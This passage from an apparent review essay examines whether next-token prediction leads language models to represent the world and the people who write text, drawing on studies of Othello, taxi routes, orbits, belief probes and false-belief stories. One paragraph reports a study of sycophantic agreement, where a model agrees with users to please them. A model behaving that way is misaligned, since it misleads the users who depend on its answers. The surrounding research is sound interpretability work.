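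Goldstein and Levinstein say they have no strong intuition about what the octopus could represent, but they argue that a sufficiently capable octopus could form hypotheses about what kind of process produced the messages. Scientists do the same when they explain their observations by particles too small to see. They also point out that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes a model's internal states, so cats are causally connected to those states even though the model has never met one. They acknowledge that there is limited direct evidence that language models form explicit hypotheses about the world.

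Bender and Koller's argument is partly right, as the two writers and the tally machine show. When two possible sources would produce exactly the same text, prediction gives no reason to favour either. Some facts about the world, such as what red looks like, may not affect what people write, but many do. How far a catapult throws depends on its arm and its load, and people who build catapults will write about the stones that fell short. With enough writing of this kind, a predictor that captured these relations would have lower loss than one that did not.

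The octopus's difficulty with the catapult depends partly on how much it has overheard. A few years of small talk between two islanders may include almost nothing about levers, whereas a language model's training text includes engineering manuals, physics textbooks and accounts of sieges. Whether knowing the relations such texts describe amounts to knowing the meaning of "catapult" is a separate question about what meaning requires, and lower loss would not settle it.

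### Whether tracking the truth helps

Levinstein and Herrmann apply similar reasoning to truth. They are responding to Shanahan's claim that the mechanisms of a bare language model cannot be sensitive to whether its words are true, and to a related argument by Bender and colleagues. They give the example of an investor who cares only about profit. She still has beliefs about companies, because she needs accurate ones to make money. Similarly, distinguishing true statements from false ones may help a language model predict the next token.

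Levinstein and Herrmann call the question of belief in language models "largely an empirical matter", because representing the world accurately does not always help an organism. Biologists and philosophers have described situations in which an organism does better by misperceiving what it stands to gain, and others in which a fixed response is better than learning about the surroundings.

Knowing the truth seems to help a model predict some human writing, but when writers are mistaken, it helps more to know what they believe. Most statements in an encyclopedia are true, so knowing the facts improves prediction. Now suppose that 80% of the texts that complete a certain sentence repeat a popular myth, and the rest state the truth. A model that assigns the myth a probability of 0.8 and the truth 0.2 has an average loss of 0.72 bits, while a model that reverses these probabilities has an average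 loss of 1.92 bits. To do better than 0.72, a model would need to recognize which writers believe the myth.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested probes meant to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether it represents a statement as true. In Meta's LLaMA 30B, the probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of a set of scientific statements after training on statements about other topics. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. The probes were detecting something that correlates with truth in plain affirmative sentences.

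In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set a higher standard, proposing four criteria for an internal state to count as belief-like. It should be accurate, cohere with related states, work the same way across topics and play a part in what the model does. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applied these criteria and found that large models were strongly sensitive to truth but only moderately coherent. Changing the models' internal activity along the directions that probes had found reliably changed their behaviour. These results are evidence that large models track truth to some extent, which the training objective alone had left open.

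### Consistency across texts

The moderate coherence may be related to the training objective. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves that even a perfect predictor can give conflicting answers to the same question.

Suppose two authors contribute equal amounts of text. One always asserts a certain claim and writes formally 90% of the time. The other always denies it and writes casually 90% of the time. When a text reaches the claim, the author will assert it with probability 0.9 if the text is formal and 0.1 if it is casual. These predictions are correct, so a model with the lowest possible loss would make them. But if the model also used them as its own betting odds on the claim, it would pay 0.90 in a formal context for a ticket worth 1 if the claim is true, and sell the same ticket for 0.10 in a casual one. A trader who took both offers would make 0.80 whether or not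 the claim was true. More data or a larger network would not remove this inconsistency.

Dragonevskiy considers the objection that this is not irrational, since style is evidence about the author. He agrees that style is evidence, but points out that a chatbot user can phrase a question either way, and the phrasing is no evidence about the claim itself. The training objective does not compare the answers to different phrasings, because the loss on each text depends only on the predictions in that text. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, he found that answers were close to coherent within one question format. However, a trader could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by combining bets across formats or on a claim and its negation.

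This is a strong reason not to equate modelling the sources of text with holding one consistent view of the world, but the theorem concerns a claim on which authors are evenly divided. When thousands of independent writers agree about the distance to the Moon, they do so because they are describing the same thing, and a model that stores the distance once can use it to predict what all of them write. The objective then favours a shared record of the facts, along with some record of who disputes them.

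### Hard tasks and capable solvers

Yudkowsky ended his post by calling it a "naked mathematical truth" that the task models like GPT-4 are trained on is harder than being a human. Kulveit objected that people also face prediction tasks with no limit on their difficulty. Predicting every signal that reaches a human retina would require understanding everything visible in the universe, and nobody concludes that people can do it. Some people also try to predict lottery numbers, but trying shows little about their abilities. Kulveit argued that comparing two tasks requires specifying how well each must be done.

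The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the same point with a version of rock paper scissors. A player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with a strong cipher. Perfect play would require breaking the cipher, so in that sense the game is very hard. But a player who chooses at random still wins a third of the time. If a trained system wins only that often, we can't infer its abilities from the difficulty of perfect play. Christiano thought that reaching GPT-4's actual loss was probably much easier than doing a human's task as well as a human does.

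In the LessWrong discussion of *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, Yudkowsky replied that the post was answering people who think a system trained to imitate human text cannot become smarter than the people who wrote it. He agreed that comparing the model's task with the human's in the abstract, with both done perfectly, would not show that the model's is harder. Kulveit also accepted the narrower conclusion. The objective keeps rewarding better prediction beyond the level of any human writer, but that doesn't determine how far a given network will get.

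A commenter called titotal argued that the objective is still limiting in practice. A model trained to predict human chess games would learn how people play, and a program built to win would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi answered that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If a game record names the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor has to model which moves lead to that result, and someone could then prompt it for a winning game. Shlomi's reply shows that the objective can reward skill at chess, but like Sutskever's argument, it depends on the predictor being good enough.

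Christiano also asked whether a model reasons in order to predict what a person will write, or reasons *by* predicting what a person will write. The loss does not settle this. A model asked how a news story will end could predict the outcome directly, or it could predict the written thoughts of someone working through the problem and reach an answer that way. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from having learned useful steps that people wrote down. Both methods would involve a model of the source, but the mechanisms are quite different.

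### "Can require", "rewards" and "produces"

The claim that low loss can require information about the source is a claim about the text. No predictor that uses only the previous word can average less than 0.68 bits on the two-writer passages, and this would be true even if nobody had built a better predictor.

The objective rewards using the source if doing so would lower the loss, but gradient training also depends on whether a small step in that direction already helps. It does in the two-writer passages, where a network that raises the probability of "yes" after a "yes" from 0.5 to just 0.51 lowers its expected loss on the next answer by about 0.02 bits, so training has a gradient to follow from the start. With a hash function, a network that has made a little progress towards inverting it would normally predict the original text no better than before, so the 94 bits remain out of reach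 even though the loss includes all of them.

Whether training *produces* a model of the source also depends on other factors, such as the architecture and the starting weights. One network might predict the yes-and-no passages by keeping a running tally, and another by comparing the latest answers each time, with almost the same loss. Chedid similarly distinguishes what attention could compute under suitable assumptions from what a trained transformer has learned to compute, and adds that neither the numerical weights nor the predictions alone are enough to determine what role each internal state plays.

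## Evidence of internal models of the world

A network can predict text well with or without tracking what the text is about, so researchers have to look inside it to find out whether it does. Most of this work uses board games, street maps, planetary orbits and artificial processes, where researchers know the right answer in advance.

An internal model consists of states inside a network that correspond to the states of something outside it, change as it changes and help to produce the output. A good case for one has three parts:

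- A probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input, can read off the outside state, such as which disc is on a square.
- An intervention that changes the activity to stand for a different state changes the output as that state would require.
- Both results hold on new cases.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a benchmark for such claims. It adds a comparison with an untrained network and requires the states found inside the trained network to follow one another in new sequences as the real states do.

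### Why a probe alone is weak

A network's activity depends on the whole text so far, which contains all the evidence about the outside state. A probe may therefore be computing the state from information that the network merely passes along. Probes can do this to some extent even when the network's weights are random. In the Othello experiment described below, a probe on an untrained network was wrong about 26% of the time, while always guessing that a square is empty would be wrong about 47% of the time.

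A very accurate probe can also find the wrong thing, as Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They studied probes that take a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. If we split the activity into uncorrelated directions, the best-fitting weight for each direction is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance of the direction + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty on large weights, which is zero in ordinary least squares. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance with the target of 1, while another has a variance of only 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the second direction dominates the probe. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01.

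The researchers tried both kinds of probe on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They gave it a person's name followed by "was born in 19" and recorded which decade it predicted. They then replaced the component of the model's activity along the probe's direction with the value from someone born in another decade. With the unpenalized probe, the prediction missed the second person's decade by about 3.7 decades (the root-mean-square error), the same as with no intervention. With a penalized probe, the error fell to about 2.7 decades, even though that probe had fitted the birth years less closely.

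A failed intervention is therefore also hard to interpret, because the network may lack the state or the researchers may have changed its activity in the wrong direction.

### A network that learned Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

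In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from such lists. Its 60 tokens stood for the 60 squares that are empty at the start, but its input included no description of a board, neighbouring squares or disc colours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games.

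The version trained on random games predicted an illegal move as the most likely next move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93% for an untrained network. To test whether it had memorized games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

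They then tested whether the state of the board could be read from the network's internal activations. A probe that could only take weighted sums of the activations was wrong about at least 20% of squares, little better than on an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer reduced the error to 1.7%.

They adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 if the network had kept predicting for the original board. They repeated this with boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have memorized which moves follow them. The average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

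Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the same network. They classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, rather than by whether they were black or white. A weighted sum then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% when using colour. Colour is harder because it depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't combine the two in the way required. The new description also made interventions easier. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity was enough to change a disc's owner, with 0.10 errors on average, or to erase the disc, with 0.02.

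Premise 3 is false for this network. Its objective was as simple as a language model's, yet it predicted moves by tracking a board that never appeared in its data. But the random games were unusually favourable to this result. Because their moves followed no strategy, a predictor had little to learn except which moves were legal, which depends on the board.

### One board or many local rules

Later work has complicated this picture without overturning the intervention results. Nanda and colleagues noticed that from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it can't have computed those moves from the complete board. Interventions on the board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. They therefore suggested that the network has several circuits, some of them shortcuts for a nearly full board.

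In 2024, jylin04 and colleagues went further and described the network's computations as "bags of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model. One such heuristic might be that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4 probably belongs to that player. Hundreds of these rules together could produce an accurate representation of the board.

This affects what the network has learned about Othello more than whether it represents the board. The rule for trapping discs is the same everywhere and fits in one sentence, whereas a network that relies on local rules may need a separate version for each square and direction. Later layers can still use the resulting board representation, and the interventions are evidence that they do.

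In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network uses the board position when it learns a new task. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board position, trained the network further on a few examples and looked at how it labelled other games. A network that generalizes by board position should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and should not systematically give the same label to games that reach different boards. On these two measures, where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning the game had therefore not given the network a tendency to generalize by board position.

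When Vafa and colleagues trained such networks to output the board itself, the boards often had mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of moves. They concluded that the networks often recover "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found the same pattern using probes in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. The probes read squares less accurately when those squares made no difference to the next legal moves, though still better than chance.

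These results are compatible with the earlier ones, which tested something different. The interventions show that the finished network uses an internal representation of the board to choose moves, while further training tests whether the network builds on that representation when it learns something else.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

In Othello, the moves determine what is on the board, but ordinary text usually leaves its source uncertain. An ideal predictor of text therefore has to keep track of probabilities, as the running tally did for the two writers. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers also track these probabilities.

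One of their examples is a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts without knowing the position in the cycle can narrow it down from the digits:

- After "01", the observer can be certain that the random digit comes next.
- After "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

In both cases, the next digit has a probability of 1/2 of being 0, but the probability that the digit after it is 0 is 1 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. Shai and colleagues call the observer's probabilities for the hidden states a belief state. Two different belief states can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones.

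Their first experiment used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. The points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers trained a small transformer on the tokens alone and fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final layer to the triangle. The mapped points formed the same fractal.

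A flexible enough fit might produce a pattern that isn't really there, so the researchers ran several controls. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed into the centre. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, as the prediction loss fell.

The second experiment used two random digits followed by a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but not distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions that could not help predict the next token but would help predict later ones. This counts against reading premise 3 as saying that a next-token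 predictor retains only what helps predict the next token.

The researchers found the match only when they combined all the layers, and they did not test how the network updates its beliefs. One hand-built transformer predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the objective doesn't require this geometry. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which have a different design, also form it.

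Shai and colleagues used probes but did not intervene on the network. In 2026, Emneby and colleagues did so, using the original network for the three-state process. Moving the network's activity along the directions of an unpenalized probe hardly changed its output, even though the probe was extremely accurate. With a penalized probe, the network's predictions changed almost exactly as an ideal observer's would, and the mean squared error fell from 0.21 to 0.002. However, a linear formula converts between beliefs and next-token probabilities in this process, so the experiment can't show which of the two the network was using.

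*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) intervened on a transformer trained on two agents that respond to each other. Replacing the network's belief about one agent produced predictions almost as close to the ideal observer's as the unedited network's. Blending the old and new beliefs in various proportions also had the expected effects. The paper takes this as evidence that the network learned how predictions depend on beliefs instead of memorizing cases.

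### Good directions from an incoherent map

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a study of Manhattan taxi routes by Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They represented the city as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. Each network had up to 1.5 billion parameters and learned from one of three kinds of data, which were the shortest routes, the shortest routes under varying traffic, and random walks.

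The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest possible route for 97% of the pairs of places that were not in the training data. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection from the network's activity.

Vafa and colleagues argue that checking whether a network's next moves are legal is a weak test of whether it has a correct model of a game. They prove that a network that predicts next tokens perfectly must allow exactly the sequences that the real rules allow, but nearly perfect predictions don't imply a nearly correct model. In their example, a version of Connect Four has 1,000 rows, and players may drop a disc into any of the seven columns that isn't full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

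Their own tests compare longer continuations. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If the routes reach different places, it should identify the continuations that are possible from only one of them.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds location | Same place treated alike | Different places told apart |
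|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest under varying traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The researchers also drew the map implied by the routes that the random-walk network generated. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. To test whether occasional mistakes alone could explain this, they added mistakes to true routes at the same rate as the network made them. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

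The faults caused errors when the networks had to take detours. When the network trained on shortest routes was forced to take its least probable legal turn at 1% of steps, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. At 10% of steps, it fell to 6%. The network trained on random walks was far more robust and still completed 51% of routes with detours at 75% of steps.

This study gives premise 3 some support. Training didn't teach the networks the map, because they could predict the training routes well without it. But the networks did more than pick the turn that most often followed the last few turns, since the right turn depends on the destination. Each test route was new as a whole but could share long stretches with training routes. A network that had learned many such stretches, and how to join them, would give good directions until a detour took it somewhere unfamiliar.

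In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) suggest that the one-step objective contributes to this. In small random road networks, they studied pairs of routes whose next steps differed but which would reach the same place in two steps. After next-token training, the internal states for these pairs were only 0.03 more similar than those for random pairs, on a scale that goes up to 1. Training on the next two tokens raised this difference to 0.21. But training on more distant tokens also encouraged shortcuts between places with no road between them, so a longer-range objective did not by itself produce a correct map.

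### Orbits without gravity

In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues also asked whether a network that predicts orbits learns the law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained the network a little further to predict this force, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times one of the masses, which does not include distance. Each of five samples gave a different formula, and none was Newton's.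 The same procedure recovered the correct law every time from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

Although the model did not learn Newtonian mechanics, it may still have learned something else about orbits. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits accurately by knowing that they are ellipses, decades before Newton explained them by a force. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so a model could predict their paths by continuing each ellipse, without representing any force.

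Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to the tokens. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. Neighbouring intervals started with unrelated random vectors, so the network had to learn from data that they were close together. It only partly succeeded. The coordinates that Liu and colleagues recovered from its token vectors formed a blurred map (R² = 0.86), in which a circular orbit broke into four clouds of points. Without reliable positions, a network can't work out distances or forces.

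They then gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the positions during training, so that small errors would not build up. With long contexts, these networks learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When the researchers also restricted attention to the most recent positions, the networks represented forces instead, as in Newton's approach.

Liu and colleagues also changed the objective slightly, replacing the prediction loss with the squared distance from the true position. But the networks that learned ellipses and those that learned forces differed mainly in how far back their input went. As with the networks that learned modular addition, the objective did not determine the mechanism. Neither mechanism was shallow in the sense of conclusion 4, since an ellipse describes the orbit rather than how often one position follows another.

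### Full, partial and patchwork models

These studies seem to conflict mainly if we assume that a network either has a world model or doesn't. A network could have a full model that keeps one consistent state for everything relevant, a partial model that tracks only some of it, or a patchwork of rules that each work in certain situations. All three can have nearly the same prediction loss on ordinary inputs.

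The shortest taxi routes contain no detours, so the training data had no continuations from places that only a detour would reach. A network could have a nonsensical map of those continuations without any increase in its loss. Random walks include every kind of legal turn, so errors anywhere on the map raise the loss. The random walks may also have helped by providing more data, 4.7 billion tokens compared with 120 million for the shortest routes. But a network of the same size trained on 1.7 billion tokens of routes under varying traffic still performed poorly.

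The evidence therefore supports, at most, a weaker claim than premise 3. Training on a simple objective can produce internal states that track a world, but it tends to do so only as far as those states help predict the training text. Anyone who calls such a network shallow has to explain the intervention results. A claim that the network has a model of its world has to specify which parts of that world the model covers and on which inputs it holds up.

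### From board games to human text

Othello-GPT shows that next-token prediction can lead a transformer to track a world it never observes, but not how often this happens in a network trained on human writing. Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and researchers could generate as many games as they liked. The belief experiments of Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They point out that a complete belief about the source of natural language would need more dimensions than a transformer's internal vectors have, so a language model could at most hold a compressed version.

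Human writing also resembles the less favourable datasets in one respect. Like taxi drivers choosing routes and champions choosing moves, people write with a purpose, and they produce only a small part of what they could write. Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested both versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games treated different openings alike when they led to the same board, and it kept making legal moves after the researchers forced unusual ones. The championship version failed both tests, though it had also learned from far fewer games. But in human writing, many people describe the same people, places and events, so training on it rewards a model for keeping a shared record of them.

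Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open models trained on real text, with up to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models 20,000 letters from an artificial process, such as "F Q V F Q". The models had to work out the process from the prompt, without any change to their weights. The team designed 30 of the 40 processes for the study, so those are unlikely to have appeared in the training data.

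The predictions of the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically about as accurate as the best possible predictions from the last three to five letters, so they alone would have been weak evidence of an internal model. But probes recovered the ideal observer's beliefs from the models' activity, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 for each model and process. In many processes, the next-letter probabilities could not account for all of the information the probes recovered.

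The researchers then replaced the activity at the last ten letters with activity representing a different belief. When they did this in the later layers, the model's predictions changed to fit the new belief about as accurately as the unaltered model's predictions had fitted the true one. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. They found the directions for these changes by fitting a map from beliefs to activity, which avoids the inflated weights of an unpenalized probe.

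This is good evidence that training on human text can produce a general ability to track hidden states, even in a process the model was not trained on. But Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well, and the smallest model sometimes did no better than a predictor that used only the previous letter. They also leave open whether the extra information in the beliefs affects predictions beyond the next letter.

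Strings of letters are very different from ordinary writing. The birth-year experiment is closer to it, because it changed how Llama-2-7B represented a fact about a real person that the model had learned from text. The model's predictions moved only part of the way towards the other person's decade. Even when the researchers chose a direction for its effect on the output, the typical error was 2.5 decades. This is consistent with an internal model that is partial, or one that stores the same fact in several places.

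Older models, at least, have done less well on tests of consistency. Vafa and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored only 0.21 out of 1 for treating such sets alike.

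*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a language model for belief states without specifying in advance what they should be about. It looked for groups of internal features arranged like the triangle in the three-state experiment, or its equivalent for more states. Only one group passed both a prediction test and an intervention test. The paper calls it an open question whether language models have such states for the hidden variables of natural language, such as the kind of discourse a passage belongs to or what its words refer to.

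## Evidence of internal models of writers

A network can predict a passage better if it infers who is writing, as the calculation with two writers showed. Real writers also differ in what they know and want, so inferring these differences could lower the loss in the same way.

### The agent-model hypothesis

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes a writer as having beliefs about how things are and desires about how they should be, which lead to an intention to communicate something and then to a text. The network receives only the text. Andreas claims that while predicting the next word, language models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer and of other people in the text, and that these representations affect the predictions much as a writer's state of mind affects what the writer says next.

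For example, a model might have to continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone has written this, so what people usually say about rutabagas is little help. A plausible continuation requires a guess about what else the writer of such a sentence believes.

A network could produce much of this evidence by learning which words tend to follow passages of a certain style and topic, without representing what anybody thinks or wants. Andreas shows a post-trained version of GPT-3 continuing a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. If Pat is a physicist, the model writes that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. If Pat has never seen the demonstration, it writes that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first. The model may have represented what Pat knows, or it may have learned that "physicist" often appears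 near correct physics. To tell which, researchers need pairs of texts that match in style and topic but differ in what somebody knows.

### Networks trained only to predict text

Andreas tested the hypothesis on a made-up encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by a single author. A third of the authors believed the statements on list A, a third believed those on list B, and the rest believed everything on both lists, even statements that contradicted each other. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a running state forward. It trained on the articles without any information about who wrote them.

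A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the type of author in 98% of new articles. Andreas then set the network's starting state to the average state for articles by list-A authors, and 89% of the articles it generated fitted that type of author.

This network was trained only on next-token prediction, so the result bears directly on that objective. But a running count of statements from each list would explain the result just as well. If each token is one statement and the lists are equally long and don't overlap, an author who believes both lists will draw the first five statements from a single list one time in 16. Even a perfect reader would therefore misjudge about 2% of articles. The network's state held about as much information as such a count could provide. In this small world, believing a statement amounts to being disposed to write it, so the network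 has nothing further to represent.

Andreas also describes an experiment on real writing by Alec Radford and colleagues, who in 2017 trained an LSTM to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. The network was not given the star ratings, but one of its 4,096 units distinguished favourable reviews from unfavourable ones with 92% accuracy. Holding that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. The unit therefore tracked something about the reviewer that lasts through a whole review, and the network used it. It is harder to say whether the unit represented the reviewer's attitude or a cheerful tone, because people who like a product usually describe it in cheerful words.

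### Guessing an author's age, home and job

Much larger models can infer a lot about strangers from what they write. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight traits, including age, location and occupation. The researchers had worked out the answers by reading the profiles, using search engines and the names of the forums, which the models did not see.

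GPT-4, which is post-trained, agreed with them on 85.5% of the traits, including 86% of locations, 78% of ages and 72% of occupations. When a commuter complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. When the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes place names and other personal details, GPT-4 still identified about 55% of locations, often from regional slang.

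These are the kinds of cue the sceptic has in mind, since a list that paired "hook turn" with Melbourne would give the same answer. The researchers also rated how hard each trait was for a person to infer. GPT-4 did better on traits that mainly required looking something up (84%), such as where people sell a certain local drink, than on traits rated one level easier that required more reasoning (78%). The researchers also asked GPT-4 for the traits directly, so the experiment shows that it can extract them on request, but not whether a model uses them when continuing a text.

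### A chatbot's picture of its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for representations of the user's traits in LLaMa2Chat-13B, a post-trained model from Meta. They generated thousands of conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. Linear probes trained on some of these conversations identified each trait from the chatbot's internal activity in the others with 94% to 98% accuracy. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which suggests that the probes used information the network had computed and not just the words of the conversation.

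To test whether the chatbot used this information, the researchers shifted its internal activity towards one trait or its opposite while it answered questions such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then tried to match each pair of answers to the two kinds of user, and did so correctly for 117 of 120 questions, where guessing would get about 60. The intervention could change factual claims as well as tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot originally suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

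This is good evidence that the chatbot has an internal state that summarizes its user and affects what it says. The state may be fairly crude. Role-played users probably resemble stereotypes more than real people do, and pushing the state towards "low status" might work by making words about budget travel more likely. Also, none of the four traits is a belief or a goal.

The chatbot had also been through post-training, which rewards adapting to a user, so the result may not be due to next-token prediction. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined a related behaviour, agreeing with a user in order to please. It compared the attention heads behind this behaviour in the base model Llama-3.1-8B and in its post-trained version. The ten strongest heads in the later part of the mechanism had almost the same effect in both (0.117 and 0.118). In the earlier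 part, the ten strongest heads of the post-trained model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model (0.116 against 0.051). For this behaviour, post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had.

### Stories that hold style and topic fixed

False-belief stories, such as the one about Sally's marble, come closer to distinguishing between the two readings. In one story from *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), David puts wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The story ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the next word should be "garage". In a matching version, David is there when Marta moves the wine, so the next word should be "fridge".

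The two versions have the same style and topic. Each passage mentions both places exactly twice, and the order of the mentions varies, so a model could not succeed by picking the more frequent or more recent word. Trott and colleagues took 192 such passages from an earlier study and measured which place each of 41 open models, many of them base models, gave a higher probability.

Fourteen of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character knew about the move. The best model was 74.5% accurate, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. The base version of OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was among the top performers. Post-training did not significantly predict accuracy, but size did: accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

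This is the evidence from human writing that bears most directly on the objective, because a model trained only on next-token prediction learned to use what a character has seen. The ability was far from universal, though, and the average model scored only 56%. The passages also share one plot, so a model might have just learned to pair "thinks" with the old location in stories where someone leaves the room.

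Trott and colleagues found that both models and people favoured the old location more when the sentence said that David "thinks the wine is in the" than when it said that he "looks for" it there. Writers often use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or wrong, and a network can learn that from word patterns. The size of the effect in people was close to the middle of the range for the models. By contrast, whether the character had seen the move affected people's answers much more than any model's. They suggest that using this information requires building a picture of the situation and of who believes what, which may be harder to learn from text.

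### Changing a character's belief inside a model

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for internal representations of people's beliefs in two post-trained 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers trained probes on single attention heads to classify a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" as true or false, first according to the facts and then according to what Noor believes.

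Many of Mistral's attention heads encoded the facts. For Noor's view, accuracy was no better than chance in most heads but exceeded 80% in a small group in the middle layers. The researchers then shifted the activity of the best heads in the direction representing "true according to the character, false in fact", and asked the models what the character believed.

| Model | Character missed the change | Character saw the change | Both versions right |
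|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unchanged | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral, steered | 66% | 85% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, unchanged | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, steered | 74% | 63% | 38% |

Steering in random directions had almost no effect. The last column matters most, because a model that always answered that the character was mistaken would get every story in the first column right. Steering made Mistral much better at telling the two versions apart, but DeepSeek hardly improved at this, so steering mainly made it more likely to attribute false beliefs. The directions found with this task also helped somewhat when the question was what the character would do next, raising Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories from 30% to 40%.

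Models' representations of other people's beliefs also seem fragile. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they shift with changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter, while representations of the facts in such stories are fairly stable.

### Beliefs, photographs and copied lists

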